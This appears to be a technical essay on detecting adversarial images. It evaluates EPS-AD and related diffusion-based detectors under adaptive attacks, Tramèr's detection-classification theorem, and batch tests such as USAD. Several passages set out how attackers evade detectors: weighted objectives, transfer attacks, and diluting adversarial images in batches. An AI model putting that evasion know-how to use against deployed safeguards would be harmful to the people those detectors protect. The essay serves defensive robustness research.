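The same problem would affect EPS-AD if a user enlarged the reference images with one program and the incoming images with another. All the incoming images might look suspicious. It would probably not affect Zhang and colleagues' transfer AUROCs, provided that natural and attacked CIFAR-10 images were resized the same way.

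Enlarging an image can also hide an attack. Suppose an attacker raises one pixel by 4 steps and lowers its neighbour by 4. If a program enlarges the image eightfold and fills the gaps with intermediate values, the jump of 8 steps becomes a slope of one step per pixel. A model trained on ordinary photographs may treat this slope as gentle shading and keep it as part of the picture. References cannot help in this case because the perturbation has become less visible in the score.

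Even within a single dataset, a change in image size can change the number of timesteps EPS-AD needs. When Zhang and colleagues shrank ImageNet photographs, it needed 50 timesteps instead of 20. So a user who moves a score model to images of another size has to choose the number of timesteps again.

Training content also matters, at least when a detector uses the full range of noise levels. Only the score model trained on CelebA distinguished CIFAR-10 images from CelebA faces (0.897). The other three trained models were at chance, including the one trained on CIFAR-10. DiffPath follows an image to pure noise, where the score depends on what the training images have in common. EPS-AD stops much earlier, so it should be less sensitive to content, but no experiment has compared the two directly.

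Compression could have an effect similar to resizing. JPEG discards much of the fine detail in each 8 by 8 pixel block of an image, and a perturbation stands out most in that detail. If the references are lightly compressed and the incoming images heavily compressed, their EPSs may differ even without an attack. References with the same compression would correct for this, but a public website receives images that have been compressed in many different ways.

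A mixed reference set solves only part of that problem. Suppose one of 500 references is an X-ray and the rest are photographs whose EPSs are far from any X-ray's. A new natural X-ray could have an average similarity of at most 1/500, or 0.002, even if it matched the reference X-ray perfectly. The detector would rate it as more suspicious than the attacked image in the example with the shifted EPSs, which had an average similarity of 0.03. Each kind of image therefore needs enough references, or a separate set with its own threshold.

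Heng and colleagues warn that models trained on natural images may not suit medical ones, and suggest including medical images in the training data. Like photographs, many scans have smooth areas and edges, so low-noise scores might still be useful. But the grain in an X-ray comes from the detector and the radiation dose, and a model trained on photographs may score it as added noise. If the amount of grain varies between scans, the scores will too, and references cannot cancel that variation.

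Purification is likely to suffer more than detection from a mismatched score model. If an ImageNet model makes every CIFAR-10 image slightly too smooth, a detector can compare each image with references that have the same error. A purifier makes no such comparison and passes the smoothed image to the classifier. Purification also tends to use more noise. At DiffPure's timestep of 100, averaging the patch of sky would leave an error of about 9 steps, so the model relies more on what it learned from its own training images.

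Reconstructing missing parts of an image is even harder, because the surrounding pixels may give little information about what belongs there. A model trained on photographs could fill a gap in a medical scan with plausible but anatomically wrong texture. Its scores at low noise might still be accurate enough to detect a small perturbation in the intact parts of the scan.

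## Attackers who know about the detector

The attacks described so far are designed to fool only the classifier, not EPS-AD. Within a budget of 4/255, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to nine integer values, so one image has up to about 10^2931 altered versions. Many of them may fool the classifier, and an ordinary attack returns whichever one its search reaches. An attacker who knows about the detector can search for one that the detector also classifies as natural.

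AutoAttack does not search for images that fool the classifier and the detector together, although Zhang and colleagues call it adaptive. A high AUROC against it therefore does not measure how well the detector works against an attacker who tries to fool both.

It is realistic to assume that an attacker knows how EPS-AD works, because the score models are public and Zhang and colleagues released their trained kernels. Computing time is not much of an obstacle either. If each step of the attack takes three times as long as one EPS-AD check, because the attacker also needs a gradient, then at the measured speeds 100 steps would take about 13 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 12 minutes for an ImageNet photograph.

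### The adaptive test of EPS-AD

Zhang and colleagues report one test of this kind in their supplement. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 4/255, they gave a PGD attacker full access to the classifier and the detector. The attacker maximises

classification loss − α × MMD²

where the MMD is between the attacked image and the natural reference images. With α = 0, this is ordinary PGD. A larger α puts more weight on looking natural to EPS-AD.

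| α | AUROC of EPS-AD | Attacks that fool the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0000 | 96% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.9859 | – |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.9681 | – |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.9353 | – |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.9303 | – |
| 10⁻³ | 0.9284 | – |
| 10⁻² | 0.9168 | – |
| 10⁻¹ | 0.9145 | – |
| 1 | 0.9154 | 4% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that EPS-AD is robust to adaptive attacks. They argue that an attacker who lowers the MMD to evade the detector also brings the attacked image closer to natural images, which makes it harder for the image to mislead the classifier.

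The argument is plausible, since an image that returned to the original would be classified correctly again. But a low MMD means only that the image's EPS resembles those of natural images according to the trained kernel. Some images may have a low MMD and still fool the classifier, and the test would have to show that the attacker cannot find them.

### Images that fool both the classifier and the detector

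An attack does harm only if the classifier mislabels the image and the detector accepts it. Zhang and colleagues do not report how often both happened. They give the success rate against the classifier only for α = 0 and α = 1, and the AUROC measures only the detector's performance.

The invented counts below show why this matters. Each row describes 100 attacked images, with the detector's threshold fixed in advance.

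| Attack | Fool the classifier | Pass the detector | Do both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 96 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed, case A | 60 | 30 | 2 |
| Mixed, case B | 60 | 30 | 28 |
| Mostly detector | 4 | 38 | 2 |

In case A, nearly all the images that pass the detector are failed attacks, so the defence works well. In case B, more than a quarter of the attacks succeed completely. The AUROC could be the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on the classifier's output. The top and bottom rows match the two success rates that Zhang and colleagues report. Neither rate is enough to tell whether the intermediate weights lead to case A or case B.

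The published AUROC of 0.9154 at α = 1 seems to include the 96% of attacks that failed to fool the classifier. If so, it is almost no guide to how well EPS-AD detects the 4% that succeeded. EPS-AD could get the same overall AUROC by ranking every successful attack below every natural image and scoring 0.954 on the failed attacks, or by detecting every successful attack perfectly and scoring 0.912 on the failed ones. At most 4% of attacks can have fooled both the classifier and EPS-AD, since only 4% fooled the classifier, but this limit applies only to α = 1.

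At α = 10⁻⁵ there is no such limit, and an AUROC of 0.9353 is consistent with many attacks going undetected. If the detector's outputs for natural and attacked images were Gaussian with equal spread, a threshold that rejects 5% of natural images would miss about 31% of attacked ones. In the worst case, every attacked image would rank above 93.5% of the natural images and below the other 6.5%, and the same threshold would miss them all.

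A suitable measure already existed when Zhang and colleagues ran their test. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) set the detector's threshold to give a chosen false-alarm rate, such as 5%, and measure the share of attacks that produce the wrong label and go undetected. A result of 94% could mean that 94% of the images fool the classifier and the detector flags none, or that all of them fool the classifier and the detector flags 6%. Applying this measure to EPS-AD would require calculating the share at every α. An attacker can also try several weights on the same image, so the defence should count as failing on that image if any of them works.

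### How strong the attack was

The result also depends on how well the attacker searched. Zhang and colleagues don't give the number of steps for the adaptive test, which suggests that they used their usual five. Five steps are evidently enough to fool the classifier alone, since the attack succeeds on 96% of images at α = 0. Fooling the classifier and the detector together is harder and may take many more steps. EPS-AD also adds random noise to each copy of the image, so the gradient that the attacker follows changes with each draw.

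The effect of α suggests a further problem, which is that the gradient of the MMD is far larger than that of the classification loss for many images. A weight of one ten-millionth lowers the AUROC from 1.0000 to 0.9859, but it should hardly matter if these two parts of the attacker's objective had gradients of similar size.

The usual loss could cause this, because it is almost flat when the classifier is nearly certain of the correct label. If the classifier gives that label a probability of 0.9999999, the gradient of the loss with respect to the label's logit is about a ten-millionth of its maximum. PGD uses only the sign of the combined gradient at each pixel, so the larger part of the gradient determines whether the pixel's value goes up or down.

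The AUROC falls only from 0.9353 to 0.9154 as α rises from 10⁻⁵ to 1. At α = 1, the attacker may be focusing almost entirely on evading the detector. If so, the 4% success rate there would be unsurprising and would not show that fooling the classifier conflicts with evading the detector. That 4% may even include images that the classifier mislabels without any attack, since classifiers of this type mislabel roughly 4% of natural CIFAR-10 images.

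The attack at α = 1 also did poorly against the detector. An attacker who cares only about the detector can leave the image unchanged, which would give an AUROC of about 0.5. The attack instead produced images that EPS-AD could still distinguish from clean ones, even though most kept their correct label.

Some of the remaining AUROC may come from PGD's random start, because the steps that follow are too large to undo it exactly. Each step moves a pixel value by 0.8 on the 0–255 scale. Five such steps can bring most values close to the original, but would leave an average error of about 0.4.

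This test shows that one short attack had difficulty fooling both systems. It is weak evidence that a longer or better-balanced attack would also fail.

### Earlier detectors that failed

Many detectors have looked robust until other researchers tested them more thoroughly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) found ways around all ten detectors they examined. Many of the ten failed even against attackers who did not know which defence was in use. Carlini and Wagner also showed that the properties researchers had believed to be intrinsic to adversarial images were not intrinsic to them.

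Bryniarski and colleagues later evaded four newer detectors published at leading conferences. For each one, they reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% and the detector's AUROC to below 0.5.

The honeypot defence, one of the four, shows how misleading an ordinary test can be. It trains weak spots into the classifier so that attackers exploit them and leave a pattern the detector can recognise. The detector had an AUROC of 0.994 against FGSM, and its developers had reported that only 2% of attacks succeeded. With perturbations limited to 0.01 (about 2.6/255) and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the stronger attack succeeded on every image. Even a threshold that rejected half the natural images stopped only 7% of the attacks.

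Bryniarski and colleagues blame the earlier, overly favourable results partly on attacks that use a fixed weight to combine two aims, fooling the classifier and passing the detector. Zhang and colleagues' test uses such an attack. It can waste its budget making an image look more natural when the detector would already accept it but the classifier still labels it correctly. The best weight also differs between images and may change during the search. Bryniarski and colleagues' attack instead works on whichever aim it has not yet achieved and is designed not to undo progress on the other.

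This doesn't prove that EPS-AD would fail, because the four detectors use other signals and the study predates EPS-AD. But the tests that those detectors' developers ran also seemed convincing at first, and some included attacks on the detector.

### Why robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that any detector robust at a budget ε can be turned into a classifier robust at ε/2. Robust detection is therefore closer in difficulty to robust classification than it seems, even though a detector only has to flag an adversarial image, while a classifier has to label it correctly.

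Suppose that a system of classifier and detector is robust for the picture of a ship at a budget of 8/255. This means that it accepts the original and labels it "ship", and that it either rejects or correctly labels every version within 8/255. An attacker now changes the picture by at most 4/255. The new classifier works as follows:

1. If the system accepts the attacked picture, output its label.
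2. If the system rejects it, search all images within 4/255 of the attacked picture for one that the system accepts.
3. Output the label of that image.

The search always finds an image the system accepts, because the original ship picture is accepted and lies within 4/255 of the attacked picture. Any image the search finds is also within 4/255 of the attacked picture, so it is within 8/255 of the original. The system labels every accepted image within 8/255 of the original "ship", so the new classifier correctly labels the attacked picture "ship".

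The search would take far too long to run on real images. Tramèr argues that the result still matters, because nobody knows how to make classifiers more robust by giving them unlimited time to label an image. The bigger obstacle seems to be a lack of training data, and the construction needs no more data than the original detector.

The theorem therefore offers a check on claims about detectors. Tramèr applied it to 14 published methods, and 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed. The survey includes the three older detectors that Zhang and colleagues also ran on CIFAR-10:

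| Detector | Dataset and budget | Robust accuracy implied by its published results | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| KD | CIFAR-10, Euclidean, 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| LID | MNIST, Euclidean, 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| MD | CIFAR-10, 20/255 per value | at least 81% | 59% |

EPS-AD is too recent to be in the survey, but it can be checked the same way. As Tramèr notes, an AUROC usually gives no useful limit on robust accuracy. A perfect AUROC does, because some threshold then separates all attacked images from all natural ones. EPS-AD has an AUROC of 1.0000 against PGD on CIFAR-10 at 4/255. If PGD were the worst possible attack and the classifier labeled 95% of natural images correctly, the whole system would have a robust accuracy of about 95%. That would imply a classifier with 95% robust accuracy at 2/255. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison, from 2021,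 reached 85%.

The more likely explanation is that ordinary PGD is far from the worst possible attack on EPS-AD, but the theorem does not rule out that EPS-AD is robust. Extra data might help. Tramèr's CIFAR-10 comparison uses classifiers trained without outside images, while a score model trained on ImageNet uses many. It is not known whether these images make detection on CIFAR-10 more robust, because Zhang and colleagues tested the ImageNet model only against ordinary attacks.

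Defences with mathematical guarantees support Tramèr's view that detection helps only to a limited extent. On CIFAR-10, the best guaranteed accuracy was 39% at a perturbation size of 4/255 for a classifier, and 37% at 8/255 for a system that can also reject images. At similar accuracy, the option to reject roughly doubled the perturbation size the defence could withstand, as expected from Tramèr's theorem.

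### Evidence from 2026

Zhou and colleagues describe EPS-AD as vulnerable to adaptive attacks based on diffusion models, citing two papers from 2023. One introduced Diff-PGD, and the other presents an attack on purification. EPS-AD did fail on Diff-PGD in the independent rerun, a weakness that an informed attacker could exploit. But Diff-PGD was not aimed at EPS-AD, so the rerun isn't an adaptive test either.

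A related kind of detector has done badly in proper adaptive tests. In *Fragile Reconstruction*, Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied detectors that distinguish real photographs from AI-generated images by how well a generative model reconstructs them. They trained three types of detector on images from each of four generators, then attacked all twelve detectors using 100 steps and a perturbation budget of 8/255. Accuracy fell from high levels to nearly 0%.

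One of the three types, LaRE², is fairly similar to EPS-AD. It adds noise to a compressed version of the image, has a diffusion model predict the noise, and averages the squared errors over several draws. Its failure shows that an attacker can control a diffusion model's noise predictions well enough to reverse a detector's decision. But these attackers only had to fool the detector, while an attacker facing EPS-AD also has to keep the classifier's label wrong, which leaves less freedom in how to change the image.

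Jiang and colleagues also tested attackers who knew neither the type of detector nor the generator behind its training images. They designed the perturbations on one detector and used them on another, and average accuracy dropped to between 49% and 52%, about the same as guessing. Keeping the EPS-AD kernel or the reference images secret might therefore give little protection, although nobody has tried this with EPS-AD.

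Evidence from robotics is more favourable. *Attacking the Trusted Imagination* (Chen, Ji and Guo, 2026) studies robots that use a world model, a network that predicts what the robot's cameras will see next. An attacker slightly alters the current camera image to corrupt the prediction. The detector runs a diffusion-type model on the prediction at a few low noise levels and measures the average length of the model's output, much as EPS-N measures the length of an averaged score.

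In the adaptive test, the attacker tries to corrupt the prediction while keeping the detector's output low. The weight λ sets how much the second aim counts. Corruption is one minus the cosine similarity between the predictions with and without the attack, so zero means no change. The third column is derived from the second.

| λ | Corruption | Share of the corruption at λ = 0 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
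| 0 | 0.279 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.241 | 86% | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.156 | 56% | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.064 | 23% | 0.06 |

Chen and colleagues conclude, as Zhang and colleagues do, that an attacker can evade the detector only by giving up the attack. The first and last rows of the table fit this conclusion, but the row for λ = 2 does not. In that row, the detector ranks attacked predictions as more natural than clean ones in most pairs, yet more than half of the corruption remains. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues counted a prediction as untrustworthy if its corruption was above 0.1, and the average corruption at λ = 2 exceeds that.

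The test covers only four tasks, so the exact values are uncertain. But it shows that even when evasion and damage trade off, an attack that balances them can still be useful. The success rates at the intermediate weights are missing for EPS-AD.

### Testing images in batches

The batch test of Zhou and colleagues, called USAD, compares incoming and reference images by their features in the second-to-last layer of the classifier. It measures two things:

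- how widely the features are spread across the batch
- how much the features of each image change when the defender adds a little random noise

USAD combines the two measurements into one number. It shuffles the incoming and reference images together many times to see how large this number gets by chance, then sets the threshold to keep false alarms within the 5% limit.

Testing images in batches helps because small differences add up. If an adaptive attacker has reduced the difference between attacked and natural images to half a standard deviation of some measurement, a detector that tests images one at a time would catch only 13% of the attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5%. At the same false-alarm rate, a test on the average of ten attacked images would raise an alarm 47% of the time, and a test on the average of 50 would do so 97% of the time.

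Zhou and colleagues tested USAD and its two measurements on CIFAR-10 against an adaptive version of PGD at 4/255. The attacker tries to raise the classification loss and lower whichever quantity the test uses. The table gives the power, the share of adversarial batches that the test flags.

| Images in the batch | Spread only | Response to noise only | USAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.186 | 0.388 | 0.818 |
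| 20 | 0.326 | 0.714 | 0.998 |
| 30 | 0.416 | 0.768 | 1.000 |
| 50 | 0.614 | 0.914 | 1.000 |

Against ordinary PGD, spread alone detects every batch of ten, so knowing about the detector helps the attacker a lot. Combining both measurements makes evasion much harder. But the objections to the evaluation of EPS-AD also apply here, because the attack again optimizes a weighted sum of its objectives, and the reported power does not show how many images still fooled the classifier.

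An attacker can also mix a few adversarial images with many natural ones. With ordinary PGD and batches of 50, USAD's power is 0.900 when 20 images are adversarial and 0.350 when ten are. Spread alone reaches 0.778 with ten, but it is the easier of the two measurements to evade. In the main experiments, Zhou and colleagues test adaptive attacks and mixed batches separately, but a careful attacker would combine them. In the example with half a standard deviation, ten attacked images among 50 would raise an alarm only about 17% of the time.

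A batch test also doesn't identify which images are adversarial, so a system that rejects the whole batch after an alarm also rejects the natural images in it. The system also has to wait for enough images to arrive before it can run the test. That delay may be acceptable for a website that checks uploads, but not for a car that has to recognise a road sign immediately. An attacker who needs only one success may succeed before the first batch is complete.

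Zhou and colleagues suggest using the batch test first and then a single-image detector, which could greatly reduce the problem of false alarms. Suppose a suspicious batch contains 20 adversarial and 30 natural images, and EPS-AD detects 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of natural images. It would flag about 20 adversarial images and 0.3 natural ones, so nearly all its alarms would be real, compared with about 9% in the earlier example without a batch test. Zhou and colleagues also show how to rank images by their contribution to the batch result, but the batch test's limit on false alarms does not apply to single images. If the attacker has also learned to evade EPS-AD, the system may detect that a batch contains adversarial images but be unable to identify them.
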